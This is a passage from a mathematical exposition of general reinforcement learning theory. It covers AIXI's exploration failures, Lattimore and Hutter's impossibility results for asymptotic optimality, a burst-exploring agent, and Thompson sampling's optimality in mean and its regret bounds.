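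In $\mu$ this is the right decision, since there is nothing to find. Now take an environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ up to step $t_0$, after which "explore" gives reward 1 at every step. This environment is also in AIXI's class, because a program for it needs only the program for $\mu$ and the number $t_0$. As long as AIXI stays, it receives the same percepts in both environments, so if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, it makes the same choices in both. In $\nu$ it then stays forever and gets 0.5 per step when it could get 1. The gap to the optimal value is 1/2 at every step after $t_0$, so the average gap tends to 1/2 instead of zero.

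Orseau calls this the good enough effect. AIXI stops exploring once it estimates that its present policy is good enough and that more exploration is likely to lose more reward than it gains. If the world then changes in a way that only exploration would reveal, AIXI does not detect the change.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal to the possibility of choosing a bad universal prior, such as the dogmatic prior. This understates Orseau's result, which holds for every universal prior. A prior with more weight on $\nu$ might make AIXI explore again after $t_0$, but AIXI would still stop exploring at some later step, and another environment in the class changes after that step.

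### Whether stopping is a mistake

*From AGI to ASI* treats it as an advantage that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. In Orseau's argument, however, AIXI can stop while it is still uncertain what exploring would bring after $t_0$, because it expects to lose more by exploring than it would gain.

In the abstract of *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), a later version of his proof, Orseau describes AIXI's behaviour as suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one". The slot machines support this view. When the risky arm has failed two more times than it has succeeded, continuing to pull it until failures lead by three lowers the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.47. The extra trials would keep the agent from abandoning a few good arms, but it would lose more on the many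 bad ones than it gained.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes its average performance over environments, so it can accept failure in an unlikely environment in exchange for success in more likely ones. But asymptotic optimality requires eventual success in every environment of the class, even the unlikely ones.

Orseau's defence depends on how accurate the prior is. If half of all risky arms really are good, no policy would do better on average than that of the agent with the slot machines. But nobody has shown that the weights AIXI gives to environments match how often an agent would meet them.

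### Hutter's self-optimising theorem

The Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally in some classes of environments. Hutter proved in 2002 that it does so whenever the class allows what he called self-optimising policies. The theorem does not guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds in every environment where some other agent can.

Let $\pi^\xi$ be the Bayes-optimal policy, and consider the histories it produces in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, one for each step, such that along these histories

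$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^{\pi_t}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}$$

An agent that switched to $\pi_t$ at step $t$ would then do almost as well as possible from then on in any environment in the class. Under this condition, the value of $\pi^\xi$ in $\mu$ also converges to the optimal value with probability 1.

The proof compares weighted shortfalls. Leaving out the history in the values,

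$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\mu^* - V_\mu^{\pi^\xi}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi^\xi}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\big[V_\nu^* - V_\nu^{\pi_t}\big]$$

The first inequality holds because the sum adds only terms that are zero or positive. The second holds because no policy has a higher value in the mixture than $\pi^\xi$, so none has a smaller average shortfall. The right-hand side goes to zero by assumption. With probability 1, the posterior weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the shortfall of $\pi^\xi$ in $\mu$ must go to zero too.

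### Why the theorem is empty for all computable environments

Hutter also proved a version for values measured from the start, but it implies nothing about AIXI in the class of all computable environments, because that class has no self-optimising policies. In one computable environment, going left at the first step brings reward 1 forever and going right brings 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. A policy that goes left with probability $q$ has value $q$ in the first environment and $1-q$ in the second, while the optimal value is 1 in both. The two shortfalls add up to 1, so no policy comes close to the optimum in both environments.

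This example no longer works if we measure value from the current step, as in the proof above. Every policy earns 0 after a wrong first step, so no policy would do better than the agent's. Lattimore and Hutter note that both their forms of asymptotic optimality would count such an agent as optimal.

The problem returns if the choice is behind a door that the agent can open at any time. While the door is shut, the agent earns 0.5 per step. Opening it brings 1 per step forever in the good environment and 0 forever in the bad one. Suppose a policy opens the door when a share $s$ of the current discount weight is still to come. It falls short of the optimal value by $(1-s)/2$ in the good environment, because it waited, and by $s/2$ in the bad one, because it opened the door. These shortfalls add up to 1/2 no matter when the policy opens the door, or if it never does. As long as a cautious Bayesian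 agent keeps the door shut, no policy meets the theorem's condition on the agent's history.

### Where the theorem applies

The condition holds if the agent can learn what it needs to know from any history while losing negligible reward. This is why Hutter's convergence result holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to every state. If there are finitely many states, the policy $\pi_t$ can ignore everything that happened before step $t$ and explore the whole environment again. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy depends on the environment but not on $t$, so it becomes a negligible share of the horizon as the horizon grows.

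The slot machines are an ergodic Markov decision process with a single state, so whether the agent can get stuck depends on how its horizon grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next step always carries 10% of the remaining discount weight. A policy loses 0.03 of value in one of the two environments whichever arm it pulls at that step, so no policy is nearly optimal in both. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, a hundred test pulls starting at step 10,000 take up about 1% of the remaining weight and almost always identify the arm correctly. The theorem then applies, so an agent that has abandoned a good arm returns to it as its horizon grows, and its value converges to 0.8.

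A growing horizon doesn't help in Orseau's environment, because the corridor grows with it. Testing the slot machine takes a fixed number of steps, while walking down the corridor always takes nearly the whole horizon.

Another agent may still succeed where the Bayes-optimal agent fails. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that Bayesian agents can fail even in a finite class of deterministic environments that all have positive weight. An example is the earlier agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, which never tries risky because it assigns a low probability to risky being rewarding.

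Sunehag and Hutter propose an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most rewarding environment it has not ruled out. In this example, it plays risky at once. If risky gives a reward, the agent has found the best action. Otherwise, it loses 0.5 once and plays safe from then on. In a finite class of deterministic environments, the agent can get less reward than it expected only finitely many times, and Sunehag and Hutter prove that it eventually acts optimally.

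This does not contradict the self-optimising theorem. The optimist does well on the history it creates by trying risky. The theorem requires a policy that does well in both environments when it starts from the history of an agent that has only played safe. Under geometric discounting no such policy exists, because from that history even the optimist has to give up reward for its first trial. Hutter hoped that the Bayesian agent would share any desirable property that some policy has. This hope therefore fails even in a class of two environments, at least for asymptotic optimality under geometric discounting.

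## Lattimore and Hutter's two-action environments: when no agent can become optimal

Orseau's theorem shows that Bayesian agents with a fixed prior are not even weakly asymptotically optimal, but other kinds of agents might be. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter therefore considered every deterministic policy, including uncomputable ones. They found that no such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, and that weak asymptotic optimality is possible for some discount functions but not for others.

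### What the two definitions require

A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ if, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap goes to zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\big] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

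In both definitions, $\pi$ itself produces the history. The optimal value is what the best policy could get from the agent's present position, so past losses don't count. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that even an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

Leike gives an example of an agent that is weakly but not strongly optimal. One slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. The agent knows this but still pulls the bad machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each of these pulls causes a gap of at least 0.1, so the gap never converges to zero. However, each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of all the gaps, and there are only 11 bad pulls in the first 1,024 steps. The average gap at that point is about 0.01, and it keeps falling toward zero.

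A weakly optimal agent can therefore make infinitely many serious errors, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter admit that averaging is somewhat arbitrary, since one could also require the number of serious errors to grow more slowly than $\log n$. They chose the weakest requirement of this kind that still made sense to them.

### An agent that must stop testing

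Lattimore and Hutter proved their results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The impossibility results also hold for any larger class that contains this one, because an agent that was optimal in every environment of the larger class would also be optimal in every deterministic computable environment.

The first proof uses two environments with two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations. In one, $\mu$, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. The best policy is to play up forever, which has value 1/2.

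Suppose a deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal. It might still play down from time to time to check whether anything has changed. Call a series of consecutive downs a block if it covers just over a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it starts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block takes 29 steps, no matter when it starts. When a block starts in $\mu$, the agent can get 1/2 per step only for the remaining three quarters of the weight, so its value is at most 3/8, which is 1/8 below the optimum. If the agent played infinitely many blocks, the gap would be at least 1/8 at the start of each one and so would never converge to zero. So after some step $T$, the agent never starts another complete block.

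The locked environment $\nu$ is identical to $\mu$ before step $T$. From then on, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down still gives 0 until the agent has played a complete block. The last down of that block gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down.

The environment $\nu$ belongs to the class, because a program can run it using only the number $T$ and the discount function. The two environments give different rewards only once the agent completes a block after step $T$. Since the agent is deterministic and doesn't do this in $\mu$, it takes the same actions in $\nu$ and never unlocks the reward of 1. Its value in $\nu$ is at most 1/2. Playing down at every step would bring 0 for at most a quarter of the remaining weight and 1 for the rest, so at every step after $T$

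$$V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi \ge \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

An agent fails in $\mu$ if it keeps playing blocks and in $\nu$ if it stops. In Orseau's proof, AIXI stops exploring because of its beliefs, whereas here the agent has to stop because strong optimality requires it.

Under geometric discounting, single downs would be enough for the proof. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each down in $\mu$ reduces value by 0.005, so a strongly optimal agent has to stop choosing down altogether. If the horizon grows, the loss from a single down shrinks, and the agent could keep trying it. The loss from a block of downs stays substantial because blocks get longer as the horizon grows.

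The lock can appear at step $T$ or any later step, and the agent still misses the opportunity. It therefore fails in infinitely many environments, some of which are very simple to describe.

Kim and Lee cite the theorem as showing that no deterministic policy can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value in the long run, for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. Lattimore and Hutter's proof supports only a smaller threshold. An agent that keeps playing occasional blocks forever falls only about 1/8 short in $\mu$, so it could continue testing and stay within 0.2 of the optimal value. If each block covers a third of the remaining weight instead of a quarter, the agent falls short by at least 1/6 in one of the two environments, and 1/6 is the largest bound possible with these rewards.

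The theorem also assumes that a program can compute the discount function, because $\nu$ uses it to set the length of each block. All the usual discount functions meet this condition. Hutter once suggested one that does not, $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$, which gives more weight to steps whose numbers have short descriptions. Lattimore and Hutter think some incomputable discount functions probably allow strong optimality, but they expect such functions to be unrealistic.

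### Doing the opposite of what the agent does

An agent can test forever and still be weakly optimal if it tests rarely enough. But no deterministic computable agent is weakly optimal, whatever the discount function.

If the policy $\pi$ is computable, so is an environment that gives a reward of 0 when the agent takes the action $\pi$ would choose and 1 when it takes any other action. In this environment, $\pi$ receives 0 at every step, while an agent that always takes a different action receives 1. The gap is always 1, so its average is also 1. Leike and Hutter later used a very similar environment to prove that no program computes AIXI's policy. The argument fails if $\pi$ is incomputable, because the environment would then also be incomputable and fall outside the class.

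Lattimore and Hutter doubt that this result matters much in practice, because the hostile environment is about as complex as the agent and the world does not usually seem to be designed against anyone. They see a possible exception where the environment is also a learning agent. Each agent could then gain by becoming more complex than the other, and this could continue without limit. Their argument also doesn't apply to the locked environment, which can be much simpler than the agent that fails in it.

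Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, though they thought it unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that a simple modification of the argument rules out strong optimality for such programs. One way is to reward an action that the agent is not too likely to take. The environment's program can estimate the agent's probabilities for the two actions more and more precisely until it finds an action with a probability below 0.6. It then pays 1 for that action and 0 for the other, so the agent's expected reward at each step is below 0.6 when it could get 1. The gap always exceeds 0.4, so the agent is not weakly optimal either.

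### A horizon that grows in proportion to age

For agents that need not be computable, the discount function determines whether weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal under the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. With these weights, at every step $t$, half of the remaining discount weight lies between steps $t$ and $2t$.

The proof again uses a plain and a locked environment, but the action down now gives a reward of 1/4 in the plain one. A block starts at some step $t$ and lasts until step $2t$.

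Suppose the agent plays a block from step 1,000 to step 2,000 in the plain environment. At every step from 1,000 to 1,500, the rest of the block covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight. The agent loses 1/4 per step during the block, so its value at each of these steps is more than 1/16 below the optimum. These steps make up a quarter of the first 2,000, so the average gap at step 2,000 is at least 1/64.

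A block from step 1,000,000 to step 2,000,000 gives the same result. If the agent played infinitely many blocks, however rarely, the average gap would rise to at least 1/64 at the end of each one and would not converge to zero. A weakly optimal agent therefore has to stop playing blocks after some step $T$.

In the locked environment, the last down of the first complete block after $T$ pays 1, and so does every later down. The agent never unlocks this reward, so its value is at most 1/2. Playing down from step $t$ on would bring 1/4 for half of the remaining weight and 1 for the other half:

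$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{8}$$

The gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every step after $T$, so the average gap cannot converge to zero. Down has to give some reward during the block because the block takes up so much of the horizon. If down gave 0 during the block, unlocking the reward would be worth only 1/2, no more than playing up.

The proof doesn't work for geometric discounting because a test then has a fixed length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block of 29 steps takes up much of the agent's first hundred steps but very little of its first million, so the agent can test forever at longer and longer intervals and its average gap still goes to zero. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, a test grows with the horizon, like the corridor in Orseau's environment. A test that starts at step 1,000,000 lasts a million steps. Spacing the tests further apart doesn't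 help, because the next test will be longer in the same proportion.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to hold for other discount functions whose horizon grows at least in proportion to time. Leike reports that Lattimore proved a general version in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, which covers every horizon that does not grow more slowly than time. That version does not cover discount weights such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, whose horizon grows only like $\sqrt{t}$.

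Replacing the discount function with a cap of 1 on each environment's total reward would not help either. Lattimore and Hutter note that all their impossibility results would still hold, but they would lose their positive result.

### An agent that explores in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every deterministic computable environment.

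The agent uses a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ of all the environments in the class. At each step, its model is the first environment on the list that has correctly predicted every percept in the history. The agent normally takes the best action according to this model, but at step $t$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/t$. A burst lasts $\log t$ steps, during which the agent chooses between its two actions by tossing a coin. The construction also works with any other finite number of actions.

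Exploration soon becomes rare. If the logarithms are natural, the agent starts about 14 bursts in its first million steps and tosses the coin about 100 times in total.

The proof that this is enough first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely many times. An environment that has made a wrong prediction never becomes consistent again, so the agent can only move down the list. It never moves past the true environment $\mu$, which makes no wrong predictions. The agent therefore settles on a final model $\nu$, which may still be wrong about actions the agent has not tried.

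Now suppose that the best policy for $\nu$ does badly in $\mu$, so that its average gap does not go to zero. Steps with a serious gap then keep making up a substantial share of the agent's steps. Because a burst starts at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, infinitely many bursts start at steps with a serious gap. If the serious gaps occurred only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of bursts starting at those steps would be only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. Weak optimality allows gaps this rare, so the agent doesn't have to detect them.

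At each step with a serious gap, some series of actions within the effective horizon would refute $\nu$. Otherwise $\nu$ would correctly predict the results of both its own best policy and the truly best policy over that period, and so would rank them correctly, except for a small error from rewards beyond the horizon.

Under geometric discounting, this series of actions has at most some fixed length $h$. A burst of at least $h$ steps produces it with probability at least $2^{-h}$. With infinitely many bursts, one of them will, with probability 1, produce the series and refute $\nu$, which contradicts $\nu$ being the final model. The best policy for $\nu$ must therefore be weakly optimal in $\mu$. The bursts, and the steps shortly before them, take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, so they don't change the limit of the average.

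Single exploratory steps would not be enough at this rate. If the agent decided separately at each step whether to explore, with probability $1/t$, it would explore at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ with probability $1/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities add up to 1, so on average the agent would explore twice in a row only once in its infinite life. It would almost certainly never find a reward that takes 29 consecutive downs to unlock. The bursts also have to get longer, because the agent doesn't know how many actions in a row it may need. Leike states the general condition that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon.

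The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose the true environment is the first locked environment with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the agent's model is the plain one. The agent plays up except during bursts, so the coin has to land on down 29 times in a row, which takes about a billion tosses on average. The agent makes only about $(\ln t)^2/2$ tosses in its first $t$ steps, so it would reach a billion tosses only at a step whose number has about 20,000 digits. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

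No program can run this agent, even with a source of random numbers, because no program can list exactly those programs that always return a percept. A program with random numbers can run the agent for a smaller class of environments that a program can list. Lattimore and Hutter's example is the class of Markov decision processes with finitely many states, deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

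The agent can be weakly optimal without true randomness. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness can replace the random choices, which makes the agent deterministic, though still incomputable.

If the list starts with the simplest environments, the agent is probably quite similar to AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter believed that adding a similar exploration component would make AIXI weakly optimal too. The burst-exploring agent's guarantee holds only for histories it has produced itself. No policy can offer the same guarantee for every history in this class, because AIXI would then also be weakly optimal, and Orseau had shown that it is not.

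### Why a randomised agent can escape the proof

Leike emphasises that the theorems ruling out strong optimality, and weak optimality with a proportional horizon, hold only for deterministic policies. In the proofs, the agent's future actions are already fixed when a block starts, so the full loss from the block reduces the agent's value. A randomised agent's value is an average over the actions it may take, so a block it will probably not play reduces its value very little.

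For example, suppose that in the first pair of environments, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent plays down with probability $1/\ln t$ from step 3 on, independently at each step, and otherwise plays up. In the plain environment, its gap goes to zero because the probability of playing down within any fixed number of steps goes to zero.

The probability of 29 consecutive downs starting at step $t$ is about $1/(\ln t)^{29}$. These probabilities add up to infinity, since any power of the logarithm eventually grows more slowly than $t$. The agent will therefore complete a block after any given step $T$ with probability 1. If it plays down forever once it has received a reward of 1, its gap goes to zero in the locked environment as well.

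The agent must make each random choice only at the step where it is used. If it drew all its random numbers in advance, its later actions would be fixed, and the impossibility proof would apply to it. For the same reason, it must not commit to a whole block. The burst-exploring agent does, so its value can drop each time a burst starts.

This example covers only one pair of environments, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a randomised agent called Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. They suspected, but did not prove, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can achieve this.

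## Thompson sampling: acting on one sampled environment at a time

A Bayesian agent can get the randomness it needs from its own beliefs. William Thompson proposed this in 1933 for medical trials, in which doctors want to find the best treatment while giving it to as many patients as possible. The method, now called Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis at random from the current posterior and then does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. If treatment A is better than B with posterior probability 0.7, the next patient gets A with probability 0.7.

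Thompson sampling remained obscure for most of the 20th century. In *Thompson Sampling*, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) answered a question open since 1933 by proving that, on slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing, the method's total loss grows at the slowest rate theory allows. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that such results show that the method works but do not explain what it optimises.

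### The algorithm

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extended the method to any countable class of environments. Their agent uses a list of positive numbers $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ that shrink towards zero. At step $t$ it does the following:

1. It draws an environment $\rho$ from the class with probability $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$.
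2. It follows the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon, $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. It updates its weights with everything it has seen and draws again.

AIXI looks for a single policy that does well on average over all environments. Thompson sampling instead averages over the optimal policies, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, put it. When it draws an environment, its action probabilities are

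$$\pi_T(a \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\pi_\nu^*(a \mid h)$$

In the earlier choice between safe and risky, environment A had weight 0.6 and B had weight 0.4. With one step left, AIXI plays safe, for an expected reward of 0.5. Thompson sampling plays risky with probability 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.

This extra exploration helps in the slot machine example. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent permanently abandoned the risky arm once failures were two ahead of successes, even if the arm was good. At that point, Thompson sampling still draws "the arm is good" with probability 1/17. If $\varepsilon_t$ is 1%, it then pulls the arm 44 times. A good arm will succeed about 35 times, which corrects the agent's belief that the arm is probably bad. If the arm is bad, the agent gives up about 13 units of reward, and the results make it extremely unlikely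 to test the arm again.

The agent keeps each sampled environment for a whole horizon because some rewards only come after a long series of actions. In 2010, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had suggested sampling a new one at every step, but their proof of convergence required a finite class of environments and strong assumptions about how the posterior behaves.

### Asymptotic optimality in mean

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

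$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_T}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi_T}(h_{<t})\big] \to 0$$

This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean. Since the gap is always between 0 and 1, the property is equivalent to the probability of a gap larger than any fixed positive size going to zero. The theorem covers random environments and needs no further condition on the discount function, so it applies even to the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, for which no deterministic agent can be weakly optimal.

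Leike explains the idea by dividing the environments into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in $\mu$, so drawing them does no harm. Others lead the agent to expect more reward than it can get in $\mu$, and it discovers this when it draws one and receives less than expected. The rest lead it to expect too little. Acting on them may never refute them, but the agent also draws environments from the first group, and the high rewards it then gets are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

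This argument is easy to make precise if the environments are deterministic. In random environments a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so the actual proof takes a different route:

- **The weights settle.** With probability 1, every posterior weight converges. Eventually a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight, and each member keeps at least some minimum weight $w_{\min}$. The true environment is in this set.
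- **The survivors agree about the agent's future.** Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that most of the posterior weight is on environments that predict almost the same percepts under the agent's own policy.
- **They also agree about each other's optimal policies.** From any step, the agent may follow a given survivor's optimal policy for the next effective horizon. This requires drawing that survivor at most twice in a row, which has probability at least $w_{\min}^2$. With $w_{\min} = 0.1$, a disagreement of 0.05 about the results of that policy would show up as a disagreement of at least 0.0005 about the agent's own future. Since the second disagreement goes to zero, the first does too.

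Suppose the agent has drawn $\rho$, and the values of these policies in $\rho$ and $\mu$ differ by less than a small number $b$. Then

$$V_\mu^* < V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} + b \;\le\; V_\rho^{\pi_\rho^*} + b \;<\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*} + 2b$$

The middle step holds because no policy does better in $\rho$ than the optimal policy for $\rho$. So the value of the agent's policy in $\mu$ is within $2b$ of the optimum.

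The third step of the proof fails for AIXI. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own policy, but that policy may never try what would be optimal in the true environment.

The posterior may not converge on the true environment, because several environments can keep their weight forever if they differ only in the results of actions that the agent has no reason to take.

### How this differs from weak optimality

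Optimality in mean and weak optimality both allow infinitely many serious mistakes, and neither implies the other. Optimality in mean requires the probability of a mistake at step $t$ to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the share of time the agent spends making mistakes to go to zero.

The agent that pulls a bad slot machine at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal. It is not optimal in mean, because it is certain to make the mistake at each of those steps. No deterministic agent is optimal in mean in all deterministic computable environments, because without randomness convergence in mean is ordinary convergence, which Lattimore and Hutter ruled out.

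For the opposite case, consider an agent that acts in blocks running from step $2^n$ to step $2^{n+1} - 1$. At the start of each block, it decides with probability $1/n$ to pull the bad machine throughout it. The probability of a mistake goes to zero, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum of $1/n$ is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent pulls the bad machine in infinitely many blocks. Each of these blocks is about as long as all the time before it, so the average gap keeps returning to about 1/2 or more.

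Leike and colleagues explicitly leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, as does Leike in his thesis. But Cohen and colleagues credit the 2016 paper with a proof that it is. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* also calls the agent weakly optimal, although it defines this as the average gap converging to zero with probability 1. The theorem implies that the expected average gap goes to zero. This is a weaker property, because the agent with the bad blocks also has it without being weakly optimal.

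In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) claim only optimality in mean, which is enough for their result about games. Each player's environment contains the other players, who are also learning, so the theorem applies only if the class contains environments with such players in them. This condition is known as a grain of truth, and they construct a class that meets it. If all players use Thompson sampling over this class, the probability that any given player is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others goes to 1. The players need not know the rules at first, or even that there are other players.

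### Two wasted steps

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. The counterexample from Leike and colleagues has two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and geometric discounting. In the true environment $\nu_\infty$, always playing $\beta$ gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Playing $\alpha$ gives 0 and starts a detour. If the agent then plays $\beta$, it gets 0 once more and the detour ends. If it plays $\alpha$ again, it gets 0 for at least two more steps. The class also contains environments $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$, where $\nu_k$ matches $\nu_\infty$ up to step $k$, after which playing $\alpha$ twice in a row leads to higher rewards.

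Until the agent tries two $\alpha$s after step $k$, nothing counts against $\nu_k$, so it keeps at least its prior weight. With probability 1 the agent will eventually act on such an environment and play $\alpha$. At this point the best action in $\nu_\infty$ is to turn back, which has value $\gamma/2$. But every policy that plays the first $\alpha$ also plays the second, and the agent has committed itself to the policy it drew. Its value is at most $\gamma^2/2$, so the gap is at least

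$$\frac{\gamma - \gamma^2}{2}$$

or 0.045 for $\gamma = 0.9$. A test at step $t$ refutes only the environments with $k \le t$, and infinitely many remain. The agent therefore wastes two steps in this way infinitely often, and the gap returns to at least 0.045 each time. The expected gap still goes to zero because the tests become rarer.

The agent fails here because it doesn't reconsider after the first $\alpha$. Leike and colleagues expect that sampling a new environment at every step would make Thompson sampling strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function, but they don't prove it. Leike adds that sampling this often would be very inefficient in practice.

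### Regret

Asymptotic optimality forgives past losses, but regret does not. It is the expected reward that the agent has lost over the first $m$ steps by not having followed the best policy for the true environment from the start:

$$R_m(\pi, \mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

Regret is undiscounted. It is sublinear if the average regret per step, $R_m/m$, goes to zero. Researchers call a class of environments learnable if some agent has sublinear regret in all of them.

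The class of all computable environments is not learnable, because it contains the earlier pair of environments in which going left or right at the first step leads to reward 1 forever or 0 forever, with the rewarding direction reversed between the two. After $m$ steps, an agent's regrets in the two environments add up to $m$, so its regret is at least $m/2$ in one of them.

### When an agent can recover

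To exclude such traps, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\big[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0$$

In the same environment, one agent follows the optimal policy for the first $t-1$ steps while another acts as badly as possible. From step $t$ on, both act optimally. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at step $t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

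Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount function. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step at home and needs 100 unrewarded steps to return from the farthest point. With discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, an agent that starts back from there at step 10,000 loses 39% of the value it would have had at home. At step 1,000,000 it loses only 5%, and the loss tends to zero over time. With geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss is 63% no matter when the agent starts back, so the environment is not recoverable even though the agent can always return.

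A geometric agent's horizon never grows, so the environment has to allow faster and faster recovery. Losing even one reward of 1 always reduces this agent's value by 1%. Slot machines are recoverable under any discount function because a bad pull doesn't affect later ones.

### From small gaps to small regret

Leike and colleagues prove that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, if the discount function meets three conditions:

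- **Every step has a positive weight.** Otherwise the agent could waste any amount of reward at the steps it ignores.
- **The weights never increase.** If they went up and down, the agent could make its costly mistakes at steps with low weight.
- **The effective horizon grows more slowly than time.** With a proportional horizon, the agent might keep spending a fixed fraction of its life on exploration.

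Geometric discounting meets all three conditions, but few environments are recoverable under it. The weights $1/(t(t+1))$ make recovery easy but violate the third condition. The horizon of the weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$ grows, but only like $\sqrt{t}$, so they avoid both problems.

The proof turns a statement about discounted rewards into one about plain sums. Recoverability ensures that the agent's position is eventually almost as good as if it had acted optimally from the start. Together with optimality in mean, this implies that from some step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted reward is less than $\varepsilon$ below that of any other policy. A lemma then bounds the average regret per step:

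$$\frac{R_m}{m} \le \varepsilon + \frac{t_0 + \varepsilon}{m} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

As $m$ grows, the last two terms vanish, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. With weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, $\varepsilon$ = 1% and a million steps, the total regret is at most about $t_0$ + 19,400. But the theorem gives no bound on $t_0$, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of steps.

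Without recoverability, even the optimal policy can have linear regret, because it maximizes discounted reward, while regret is computed from undiscounted reward. Suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ has to choose once between a single reward of 1 followed by zeros and a reward of 0.4 at every step. The first option has value 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the optimal policy takes the single reward. Its regret after $m$ steps is $0.4m - 1$.

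The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls a machine paying 0 instead of one paying 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows only logarithmically, but it is not optimal in mean under geometric discounting.

### One hidden arm

Thompson sampling can also do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues describe $n$ equally likely environments, each a slot machine with $n+1$ arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One of the other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. The environments differ only in which arm gives 1.

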